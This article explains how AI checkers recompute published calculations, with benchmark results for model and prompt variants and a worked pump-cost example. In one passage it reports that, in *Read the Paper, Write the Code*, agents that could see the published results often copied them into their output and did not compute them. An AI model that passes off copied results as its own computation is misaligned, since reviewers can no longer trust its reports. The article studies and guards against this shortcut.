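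The complaint about the workflow was still reasonable. A percentage calculated by changing a value in the spreadsheet is easier to trust than one a model has guessed, and a researcher can repeat the change. GiveWell replied that it had since built its own multi-agent system, with several reviewing "personas" and quality-control stages, and that this worked better than the original. GiveWell's researchers could find out which system produces more useful critiques by judging a mixed list from both without knowing which system produced each critique.

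## Experiments on making the checker compute

GiveWell's new system and the one its critic built each changed several things at once, so neither shows which change helped. Zubeldia and colleagues came closer to changing one thing at a time. They ran Claude Opus 4.7 both as a single call and inside Claude Code, where it could run Python, search files and download preprints. They tried three prompts:

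- the one-sentence request for a referee report
- a short prompt of 471 words, which names four kinds of error to look for and gives a brief example of each
- a long prompt of nearly 6,000 words, compiled from the working instructions of Skepthical, their own multi-agent reviewer

They also gave these prompts to other companies' models as single calls. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each checker found in the astrophysics papers. The last column shows the percentage of each checker's flags on unaltered copies that were false.

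| Checker | Prompt | Numerical | Mathematical | Citations | All errors | False-flag share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, single call | One sentence | 55.8 | 32.5 | 9.3 | 36.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude, single call | Short | 86.7 | 52.4 | 26.7 | 52.5 | 19.3 |
| Claude, single call | Long | 79.1 | 55.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 | 5.2 |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 42.2 | 19.0 | 8.9 | 28.8 | 7.4 |
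| Claude Code | Short | 88.9 | 71.4 | 20.0 | 53.1 | 16.7 |
| Claude Code | Long | 91.1 | 71.4 | 26.7 | 61.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.5, single call | One sentence | 80.0 | 73.8 | 22.2 | 60.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5, single call | Short | 88.9 | 90.5 | 28.9 | 68.9 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.5, single call | Long | 79.5 | 75.6 | 18.2 | 61.3 | 3.4 |
| Skepthical | Its own | 80.0 | 73.8 | 46.7 | 70.6 | 2.8 |

### Telling the checker what to look for

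The choice of model made the largest difference overall, but the prompt also mattered a great deal. With the same model and tools, replacing the one-sentence request with the long prompt raised Claude Code's detection rate from 28.8% to 61.0%, and its rate for numerical errors from 42.2% to 91.1%. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions (a 30% prior chance of an error and a 5% false-alarm rate), a pass would lower the chance of a numerical error only to 21% with the one-sentence request, but to 4% with the long prompt. A review with the long prompt cost $1.73 per paper, about five times as much, and took just under nine minutes, about six times as long.

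According to its logs, the agent in the astrophysics reviews wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts with the long prompt and none with the one-sentence request. It also found 22 more of the 45 numerical errors with the long prompt, so the scripts could in principle account for nearly all of that gain. But most of the gain may not have required them, because Claude found 79% of the numerical errors with the long prompt and no tools.

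Much of the gain seems to come from naming the kinds of error. The short prompt, which does little else, accounted for about 24 of the 32 points that Claude Code gained. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematical solutions. Asking models to classify errors when judging solutions raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of every model tested. The score of QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, rose from 52.9 to 66.7.

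The short prompt named the four kinds of error that the researchers had planted, an advantage that an ordinary user wouldn't have. The prompt would probably help less with other kinds of error.

With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 improved only from 60.5% to 61.3% on astrophysics. It already found 80% of the numerical errors with the one-sentence request, so it had less to gain there than Claude did. On the machine-learning papers, the long prompt raised its total by 17 points. GPT-5.5 did better on astrophysics with the short prompt than with the long one, so adding instructions does not always help.

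The short prompt also led to more false objections. In astrophysics, 17% to 27% of the single-call models' objections were false with the short prompt, compared with 3% to 6% with the long one. Most of the extra false objections were about mathematics. Choosing between the prompts therefore means weighing detection against the time spent on wrong objections.

### Giving the checker tools

With the long prompt, adding tools raised Claude's detection of numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by 12 points and of mathematical errors by 16. Tools made no significant difference on the machine-learning papers, which had fewer equations and numbers to check.

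The astrophysics gains are uncertain. When the researchers resampled the papers, each gain disappeared or reversed about 4% of the time, and a few of the 80 comparisons they made across the two fields would reach that level by chance. With the short prompt, tools raised mathematical detection by 19 points but numerical detection by only two, from 86.7% to 88.9%. Some of the 12-point gain may therefore be due to the single call doing poorly with the long prompt.

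With the one-sentence request, the agent with tools did significantly worse than the single call in both fields. In astrophysics, it found 28.8% of all errors, compared with 36.7% for the single call. The agent didn't run any code, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the single call couldn't run code either.

### Checks that the system always runs

Claude Code could also download the papers an article cited, and the long prompt gave it reason to, but according to the logs it never did. Skepthical always retrieves cited papers, and it found 46.7% of the false citations in astrophysics. None of the other eleven systems in the main comparison found more than 26.7%.

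Retrieval probably explains most of this lead. Skepthical's reviews identified 21 of the 45 false citations. The section based on the retrieved papers identified 11 of those 21, and the other ten, or 22% of the 45, were identified only elsewhere in the reviews. GPT-5.5 identified about the same share with the one-sentence request and no sources. Claude sorted the detections in a single pass, so the split is approximate.

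The enforced check made no measurable difference in machine learning, where Skepthical found 53.3% of the false citations and three systems that did no retrieval found 58% to 60%. The models had probably been trained on more of that literature, and more of those errors were recognisable from general knowledge of the field.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) provides further evidence for giving a checker the source document. Judges had a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587 without it and at least 0.775 with it. Balanced accuracy averages the share of sound work and the share of faulty work that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

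A rule can also stop an agent from giving up too soon. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce published results in computational physics, but sometimes wrongly reported that a software feature it needed was missing. The researchers gave it two short reference files and required it to consult them before reporting a missing feature. The false reports disappeared in a test on 15 papers.

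### How Skepthical checks a number

Skepthical's procedure for numbers leaves the arithmetic to ordinary code:

1. Two models from different companies separately list the paper's numerical statements. For each one they quote at least eight consecutive words from the paper and copy the number exactly as printed.
2. A program keeps the statements on which the two lists agree. A third model then reads each quotation, without being told which number the others copied, and has to report the same one.
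3. One of eleven fixed functions does the arithmetic, such as adding up a table row or calculating a ratio. The program compares the result with the printed value.

Another model then reads the whole paper for numerical problems that these steps missed. Skepthical labels its findings as not mechanically verified.

This design prevents many copying mistakes, but it can only test statements that the models have selected. The numerical section of Skepthical's reviews found 27 of the 45 planted numerical errors, and other parts of the reviews found nine more. The 18 errors that the numerical section missed were in statements it had never selected for a check. The citation checks had the same problem, because Skepthical picks at most ten cited claims from a paper and then up to three more that look suspicious. It also downloads sources only from arXiv, so it can't open a journal article that has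 no copy there.

The fixed functions also limit it, because they cover sums, differences, ratios and percentages but not products. They could have checked the black plastic paper's multiplication of 60 by 7,000 only if both models had restated it as a ratio. Otherwise, another part of the review would have had to catch the error.

Computer algebra contributed less than the arithmetic checks. Skepthical's reviews found 31 mathematical errors, but its mathematics section identified only seven of them. Models reading the whole paper found most of the others.

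### Three companies' models

Skepthical combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas Claude Code uses only Anthropic's. When Skepthical beats Claude Code, it could be because of its enforced checks, its mixture of models, or its larger number of calls. Its 27-point lead on general issues, such as contradictions between sections, probably comes more from having several models read the paper than from any calculation. Zubeldia and colleagues didn't compare Skepthical with a group of models that cost as much to run but had no enforced checks, so their results can't separate these explanations.

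Using models from different companies may matter less than it seems. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) planted 46 faults in three software services and compared tests written by the model that built the software with tests written by a separate verifier. The verifier started without the builder's conversation or tests, and its tests caught more of the faults. Using a different company's model as the verifier didn't improve detection further. This was a small experiment on software, but it suggests that separating the check from the original work can help even when the same model does both.

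GPT-5.5 with the short prompt nearly matched Skepthical overall, finding 68.9% of the astrophysics errors compared with 70.6%. On machine learning papers, the two were less than a percentage point apart. GPT-5.5 was significantly better at finding errors in numbers and mathematics in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper, while a single GPT-5.5 call typically took a minute or two and cost around 50 cents.

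Apart from citations, Skepthical's clearest advantage over that single call is its lower share of false flags, 2.8% compared with 17.1%. But Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical flags, and it was likely to accept an objection it had already confirmed. Most of the single call's extra false flags were mathematical, so the real difference could be smaller.

Different kinds of checker may be worth combining. On numerical errors in astrophysics, the errors Skepthical found were almost uncorrelated with those Claude Code found using the long prompt. If their misses were independent, the two together would find about 98% of the errors. This estimate is based on only 45 errors, but the result is more encouraging than that of the repeated runs on the cancer model, which missed some of the same errors.

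### Solving the problem before seeing the answer

A checker that sees a plausible answer first may look for reasons to accept it. A possible remedy is to have it work out its own answer first and then compare the two. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small open-weight models that answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers. The table gives averages over five datasets. The third column is calculated from the published balanced accuracies, and the last column assumes that 30% of the answers are wrong.

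| What the model does | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | Chance of an error after approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges the answer directly | 73% | 16% | 27% |
| Answers again without seeing the first answer, then compares | 90% | 5% | 29% |
| Records what the image shows, then judges the answer | 59% | 26% | 25% |
| Tests one visible detail that separates the answer from an alternative | 40% | 38% | 21% |

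Having the model solve the problem again reduced false alarms but made wrongful approvals more common on all five datasets, so the model's approval carried almost no information. When the original answer was wrong, the model gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time, without seeing the original. Tests of judges usually can't distinguish this kind of shared mistake from a general tendency to approve. All six models were also more likely to approve their own wrong answers than those of other models.

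MirageCheck, the method in the last row, also makes the model answer again, but uses the new answer only to turn the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. A fresh copy of the model answers that question without seeing either original answer, and its observation is used to determine which one the evidence supports. For a calculation, the equivalent would be to settle a disagreement between 42,000 and 420,000 by multiplying the inputs, instead of asking which number looks right. MirageCheck nearly halved wrongful approvals, but it also rejected 38% of the right answers.

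These results are probably a worst case for checking published calculations because the models were small, they judged their own work, and a second look at an image can fail for the same reason as the first. Python will multiply correctly whoever wrote the paper, but a model that misreads an input or chooses the wrong formula could repeat that mistake before Python does any arithmetic.

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had each of eleven older models judge another model's answers using its own answers as a reference. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, this improved a model's judgements only if the model could answer more than half of the questions correctly. The threshold will vary between tasks. Lin and colleagues warn that a model may reject a correct answer because it differs from its own wrong answer.

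A wrong reference solution can mislead a model even when someone else supplies it. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), researchers gave models a deliberately incorrect solution to use when marking students' work. In some cases the models gave almost no marks to correct answers that differed from it. The quality of the reference can matter more than the strength of the model doing the marking. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues found that a small model with better references agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4o did with references written by a model.

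Asking a checker to solve the problem first can also make its task unnecessarily hard. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematical problems and judged the steps in those same solutions. All three judged steps correctly more often than they wrote correct ones. For a long derivation, a checker may therefore do better by following the author's steps than by attempting its own. Arithmetic from printed inputs is different because a short program can do it reliably.

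### When the check itself is wrong

A checker that writes code can make mistakes in it. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that judge whether an AI agent completed a task correctly. They then ran these programs on valid and invalid solutions to 222 tasks.

The programs mostly erred by rejecting valid solutions, unlike the lenient judges of student feedback. Those written by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67% of valid solutions and rejected 95% of invalid ones. If 30% of solutions were wrong, a pass from such a program would lower the chance of an error to about 3%, while a rejection would raise it to only about 55%. Across all the models, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions.

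In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, around nine in ten false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task. One such program, written by a model, was meant to check a request for a new credit card. Its list of permitted operations left out a harmless look-up that the task allowed. All nine valid solutions used the look-up, so the program rejected them. The model had tested the program on an example without the look-up, and even that example had failed.

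A model that writes a calculation check could similarly leave out a permitted adjustment, so that the check flags every correct version of the calculation. Running the check on an example with a known correct result would expose this. Sion and April's verifier also wrote tests with the wrong expected result, though rarely.

Pezeshkpour (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, had a model write Python checks and then searched for better versions by comparing their results with known outcomes. The largest reported gain in F1 score over the first drafts was 55 points, which shows how poor a first draft can be. When a model could use the improved checks as a tool, its accuracy rose by up to 17 points.

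Access to a general code tool may not be enough for checking mathematics. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found in preliminary tests that a standard code interpreter worked poorly for judging mathematical answers, so the researchers built a separate tool with instructions to check the arithmetic. *AMTFV* (2026) has the model state what needs checking in mathematical terms, then pass it to software for the calculation. This improved average accuracy by up to 8.3 points over the best existing method tested.

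A checker can still make mistakes when its code runs correctly. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) explains that checking a step in isolation can lead to rejecting a claim that is true under the problem's assumptions. For instance, a program might reject √(x²) = x because it fails for negative numbers, even though the problem states that x is positive. Such checks also can't determine whether the solution started from valid premises.

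A check can also be too easy to pass. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers written by AI agents in which a number is real but belongs to something else, such as a different experiment. A program that only confirms that the number appears somewhere in the agent's results will miss this error. It has to compare the number with the specific result the sentence describes.

### A record that others can rerun

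Computation can be useful even when it doesn't find more errors, because other people can rerun a saved calculation. Zubeldia and colleagues make this argument for Skepthical, which found the same share of numerical errors in astrophysics as GPT-5.5 did when given the one-sentence request. GPT-5.5's reviews don't show whether it recalculated a value or merely found it plausible.

Checks of this kind existed before language models. The program statcheck recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed in psychology papers. *Beyond fabrication* cites a 2016 study in which statcheck recalculated about 250,000 p-values and flagged at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. A reader who doubts a flag can recalculate the p-value from the same printed numbers.

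The record is particularly important when a reproduction only partly succeeds. The agent in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* reproduced 75.8% of 571 published values to within 5%. The remaining published values are not necessarily wrong, because the agent may have used different settings or made a mistake.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) describes a way to investigate such differences in social science. One agent writes new code from a paper, and if its results differ from the author's, another model compares the two programs. This model first checks whether necessary data are missing, then finds the lines in both programs that calculate the differing value and quotes the agent's code as evidence. A person can read those lines and judge which program is wrong.

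When a checker reports no errors, the most useful part of its record may be the list of what it did not test. Skepthical's mathematics module must list every numbered equation it omits and give a reason. Its numerical module keeps a separate list of statements that only one of the two models found. If the number a reader cares about is on one of those lists, the absence of a flag is not evidence that the checker recalculated it.

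## A procedure for recomputing a published calculation

A reader can test whether a published calculation is right by combining several kinds of check into one procedure. Different researchers proposed the steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

1. List the values that the conclusion depends on.
2. Trace each input to the table, dataset or document it came from.
3. Recompute each result in code, without seeing the stated result.
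4. Compare the two within a tolerance.
5. Test the units, and test the result against limits that it can't exceed.
6. Vary the premises, and find out whether the important ones are true.
7. Report what remains unchecked.

An invented calculation with three errors shows what each step contributes. A consultant writes that a 7.5 kW pump runs 8,760 hours a year at 85% load, on electricity that costs $0.12 per kWh. The consultant calculates that the pump uses 55,845 kWh a year and costs $6,701 a year to run, or $670,000 over ten years. The consultant therefore recommends an $18,000 upgrade that would cut the pump's electricity use by 30% and so save $201,000.

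### Listing the values and tracing the inputs

The list works backwards from the conclusion. The upgrade pays for itself if it saves more than $18,000 in ten years. The saving depends on the 30% cut, the ten-year cost, the yearly cost, the yearly consumption, and the four inputs: power, hours, load and tariff.

The checker should write this list before examining any of the values. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who asks a language model whether a conference schedule has any clashes. The organiser writes down every requirement before the conversation starts, so the model's answers can't change what the organiser checks. A complete list also prevents omissions like those of Skepthical, whose numerical section missed 18 planted errors in statements it had never selected.

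Next, the checker compares each input with its source. The calculation uses an electricity tariff of $0.12, but the site's bill gives $0.21. If the supplier's price list had a $0.12 tariff for large factories only, a checker that just searched the list for "0.12" would find it and pass the input.

*Beyond fabrication* reports that, in papers written by AI agents, this kind of search accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The researchers' own program also tested whether the text around a number identified the right result. Of the 85 numbers it certified, human annotators could trace 78 to the right source, but the program certified only about a quarter of all the numbers. A language model given the same evidence traced more numbers correctly but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

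Those researchers had the agents' complete files, but a reader of a consultant's report may have only a citation for an input, or nothing at all. The reader then has to list that input as unchecked.

### Recomputing without the stated result

The checker runs a few lines of code on the printed inputs and gets 55,845 kWh a year, which costs $6,701 a year and $67,014 over ten years. The stated $670,000 is therefore ten times too high. A second run with the traced tariff of $0.21 per kWh gives $11,727 a year. Running the printed inputs first separates the two errors. With only the second run, every cost would have differed from the report's, and the checker would not have known why.

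Whoever recomputes the values shouldn't see the published results. In early versions of the system described in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, agents that could see those results often copied them. The researchers then blanked out every number in the results tables and checked the agents' code for hard-coded results.

A medical physics test suggests another reason to keep the stated result hidden. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) had 12 models, without tools, do calculations such as the machine setting for a radiotherapy dose, and also check a colleague's answers. When checking, the models saw either the colleague's full working or only the final result. Five caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors either way and raised false alarms on at most 4% of correct work. Most of the errors were large, though.

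Nusrat then tested one smaller error in 20 cases. The colleague had left out a correction for distance, which made the result 3% to 6.5% too high. Claude Opus 5.5 applied the correction in all 20 of its own calculations, but when asked to judge the colleague's wrong results, it accepted 6 of the 20. Seeing the colleague's working didn't always help. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations, but was one of three models that accepted 16 to 18 of the 20 faulty worksheets.

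A program that compared Opus's 20 answers with the stated results would have flagged every one, so it seems safer to ask a model only for the calculation and leave the comparison to code. The test doesn't show why the models accepted answers that their own calculations contradicted.

The code needs its own test. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests judging agents' tests by whether they accept valid programs and catch deliberately introduced errors. The pump code, for example, should return a cost of $1 for a 1 kW load running for one hour at $1 per kWh.

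### Comparing within a tolerance

Authors round the inputs they print, so a correct recomputation may not match exactly. A tariff printed as $0.12 could be anything from $0.115 to $0.125, which changes the yearly cost by about 4% in either direction. If the consultant had used an unrounded tariff, a checker who allowed only a 1% difference could flag a sound calculation.

Nusrat based the tolerances on this kind of sensitivity. A program shifted the decimal inputs at random by up to 0.05%, recorded how much the answers changed, and added the rounding of the final answer. For most types of calculation, this gave a tolerance of 1%. A checker should set the tolerance before seeing the comparison, to avoid the temptation to widen it until the numbers agree.

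In the same test, two corrections that the protocol for calibrating a radiotherapy beam requires had such small effects that comparing final answers never caught the omission of either. Errors can also cancel out, as two did in GPT-6 Luna's calibration answers, keeping the final answers within the tolerance. Comparing intermediate values, such as the 55,845 kWh, can expose some errors that comparing final answers misses.

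A mismatch between a recomputed result and the published one doesn't show which calculation is wrong. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a prototype that turns a paper's methods section into code and reports discrepancies. Some discrepancies come from errors in the code, and others from steps the paper didn't describe. Missing details were also the main source of mismatches in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, which used 48 papers whose results people had already reproduced. Even the best agent's estimates fell outside the usual margin of error around the published estimates in up to a fifth of cases.

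In Nusrat's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly flagged correct results 16 times and proposed a wrong replacement each time. An author therefore shouldn't adopt the checker's number without verifying it.

### Units, limits and certificates

The pump calculation passes a unit check because multiplying kilowatts by hours and by dollars per kilowatt-hour gives dollars. The check misses all three errors because each is a wrong number with the right units. Software can check units, and both Nusrat's grader and the reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built do so with pint, a Python library that tracks them.

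A limit is more useful here. Running the pump at full load without a break for ten years would cost $78,840 at the stated tariff, so $670,000 is impossible. Nusrat measured a similar test, using a program that did no calculation and only flagged results outside the normal range for their type. It found 37% of the planted errors and flagged 5% of the correct results. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a test of models on condensed-matter physics, recommends unit checks, conservation laws and limiting cases as ways to improve models' derivations, but the researchers did not test this proposal on finished papers.

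The applied mathematician John D. Cook calls such tests consistency checks in *Automation and Validation*. One of his examples is checking that the inputs to a transaction equal its outputs. A correct result must pass such a check, but a wrong one can too.

Cook also describes certificates, which let someone verify a solution with much less work than finding it. For instance, someone who has solved an equation can supply the solution, and anyone can check it by substituting it into the equation. If the consultant had written that the upgrade breaks even at 4,482 running hours a year with a tariff of $0.21, a checker could put those hours into the formula and confirm a ten-year saving of $18,000. This would confirm the break-even point, but not how long the pump runs.

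### Questioning the premises

The consultant used 8,760 hours, which is every hour in a year, and so assumed that the pump never stops. Nothing in the report contradicts this, and the number is as believable as the ones Claude missed in the cancer model.

Varying the assumptions shows which ones are worth asking about. Changing the load from 85% to 70% or 100% changes the cost by about 18%. The running hours could plausibly range from 1,000 to 8,760 a year, and the cost varies almost ninefold across that range. A model can do these calculations and point out that 8,760 hours means continuous running, but someone has to ask the site for the actual hours. At the 4,000 hours a year recorded in the site's log, the cost falls to $5,355.

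| Errors corrected so far | Cost per year | Cost over ten years | Saving from the upgrade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $6,701 | $670,000 | $201,000 |
| Ten-year total | $6,701 | $67,014 | $20,104 |
| Ten-year total and tariff | $11,727 | $117,275 | $35,182 |
| Ten-year total, tariff and hours | $5,355 | $53,550 | $16,065 |

The recommendation looks right until the last row, where the saving falls below the $18,000 price. Correcting the tariff also moved the yearly cost further from the true figure, because the low tariff had partly offset the excess hours.

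If the checker had done only one of the steps, it would have passed at least two of the errors.

| Step done alone | Error it finds | Errors it passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputation from the printed inputs | Ten-year total | Tariff, hours |
| Source tracing | Tariff | Ten-year total, hours |
| Unit check | None | All three |
| Upper limit | Ten-year total | Tariff, hours |
| Question about running hours | Hours | Ten-year total, tariff |

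Even a formal proof can rest on false premises. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook looked into formally verified collision-avoidance software that was guaranteed to work only under conditions such as two objects flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude. He points out that nobody would need collision avoidance if everything flew so perfectly.

### How many passed checks are enough

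Zhang and colleagues offer a rule for deciding when enough checks have passed. It comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited resources questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust.

The verifier first chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim. For each check, the verifier must also know q, an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes, given everything that happened in the earlier checks. The evidence starts at 1, and every passed check multiplies it by 1/q. The verifier accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if any check fails.

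With q = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the evidence has to reach 20. It doubles with each pass, to 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32, so the claim needs five passes.

The rule works because the evidence for a false claim doesn't grow on average. A pass doubles the evidence, but the check fails at least half the time, which drops it to zero. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The verifier can therefore choose each check based on the earlier results and stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

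If the prior chance of an error is 30%, as in the earlier example, and there are no false alarms, a claim accepted at δ = 0.05 has about a 2% chance of being false.

Some checks have at most a 0.5 chance of missing an error. Suppose a paper states that multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, gives a third, C. A checker can pick a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same column. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. For large matrices, this takes much less work than multiplying A by B.

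Spot checks are far less likely to find an error. If one of 100 values is wrong, checking a random value finds it 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person who does at least 90% of such checks correctly would need 332 of them to reduce the chance of missing the error to 5% (δ = 0.05). Checking all 100 values once is quicker, and the pump calculation has few enough values to check every one.

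Mistakes in carrying out the checks weaken the evidence. If the verifier does each check correctly with probability c, the limit on a false claim's chance of passing one check rises from q to 1 − c(1 − q). With c = 0.9, a limit of 0.5 becomes 0.55, and five passes are no longer quite enough to bring the overall limit down to 5%. Extra checks give a true claim more chances to fail. In one matrix example, Zhang and colleagues wanted to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Under their formulas, five checks guaranteed both, but four or six did not.

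The rule is hard to apply to a language model because nobody knows the model's q. An average detection rate of 80% doesn't mean that q is 0.2, since the model may miss some kinds of error every time. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the rule with people, but they simulated conversations in which one model questioned another about its answers, without the checks the rule prescribes. On a set of very hard exam questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged, compared with 25% of the right ones. An answer is therefore not necessarily more likely to be right because a model questioned it and then accepted it.

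### Errors that author and checker share

Suppose five models recompute the pump's cost, and all of them take the 8,760 hours from the consultant's report. None can find the error in that figure, so for this error q is 1. Each pass multiplies the evidence by 1, so it stays at 1 however many models agree. Someone who assumed a q of 0.5 would calculate the evidence as 32 and accept the calculation.

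Even occasional shared errors can push the share of faulty calculations that pass above the 5% limit. Suppose the checker repeats the author's error in 20% of faulty calculations, and each check has an independent 50% chance of catching any of the others. Five checks would then pass 22.5% of all faulty calculations (0.2 + 0.8/32), compared with about 3% if no errors were shared. More checks of the same kind could not bring this below 20%.

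Nusrat found such an error in the medical physics test itself. Two programs computed the reference answers for 60,000 items and agreed to about 15 digits. But both followed the same written specification, and an AI coding assistant had helped write the specification and both programs. When Nusrat read the official report on radiation shielding, he saw that the specification misstated the report's rule for how much shielding to add when two radiation sources need barriers of similar thickness. Further comparisons of the two programs would never have revealed the mistake, which mattered in only 2 of the 20 most complex shielding calculations in the test.

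Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, used language models to develop economic theory. In one experiment, Claude proposed results and OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them. Codex exposed three false claims, including one that a system of payments to instructors could balance its budget. But Koren warns that a verifier's failure to refute a claim does not prove it correct, because proposer and verifier may both accept the same flawed step. Two other runs separately arrived at the same formula, but both used the same Claude model and could have shared its mistakes. This single case study shows that refutation can catch real errors, but not how often.

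Checking with a new source or a different method is therefore more useful than repeating the same check. In radiotherapy, professional guidance recommends calculating each machine setting a second time, with an independent method and independent data.

### Reporting what remains unchecked

Koren recommends keeping a ledger of open obligations, a list of everything an argument needs but nobody has yet verified. Each gap goes on the list as soon as someone notices it, and the list accompanies the finished paper. The most polished of Koren's three outputs was the least verified and had no numerical check.

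For the pump, the ledger would include the 85% load, the 30% cut and the meaning of "7.5 kW". Manufacturers usually rate motors by the mechanical power they deliver, which is less than the electrical power they draw. If this motor is 90% efficient, the ten-year saving rises from $16,065 to $17,850, still less than the price of the upgrade. If it is 88% efficient, the saving is $18,256, which is more than the price. The recommendation therefore depends on what "7.5 kW" means, which none of the steps so far would have flagged.

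A number marked "not checked" may still be correct. In two samples of numbers that the program in *Beyond fabrication* couldn't certify, human annotators traced 57% and 72% to a suitable source. Treating every uncertified number in these samples as an error would have meant rejecting more sound numbers than faulty ones.

### What the procedure costs

Recomputing a calculation is cheap when the numbers are supplied. In Nusrat's test, which supplied nearly all of them, Claude Opus 5.5 completed the 1,200 calculations and checks for $22.47, or about two cents each, and GPT-6.1 Sol completed them for about half a cent each. A checker working from a published paper first has to find the values, so a full review such as Skepthical's costs dollars instead of cents.

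Tracing sources and questioning premises take people's time. For the pump, someone has to find an electricity bill and get the running hours from the site. People also have to rule out false alarms, which can outnumber real errors when errors are rare.

Nobody has tested all seven steps together on published calculations. Zubeldia and colleagues measured gains from code and enforced retrieval, which cover only some of the steps. The closest test of several checks in sequence, in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), put AI-written scientific code through a series of automated checks and reviews, which stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. The researchers then repeated the test with one check switched off at a time. The same method could show which of the seven steps are worth the effort.

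Koren starts with the checks that take the least work, so that a claim that fails early needs no further checking. A reader who only wants to know whether to trust the consultant can stop at the ten-year total, which is reason enough to send the report back. Anyone deciding on the upgrade has to continue, because the arithmetic alone still supports buying it.
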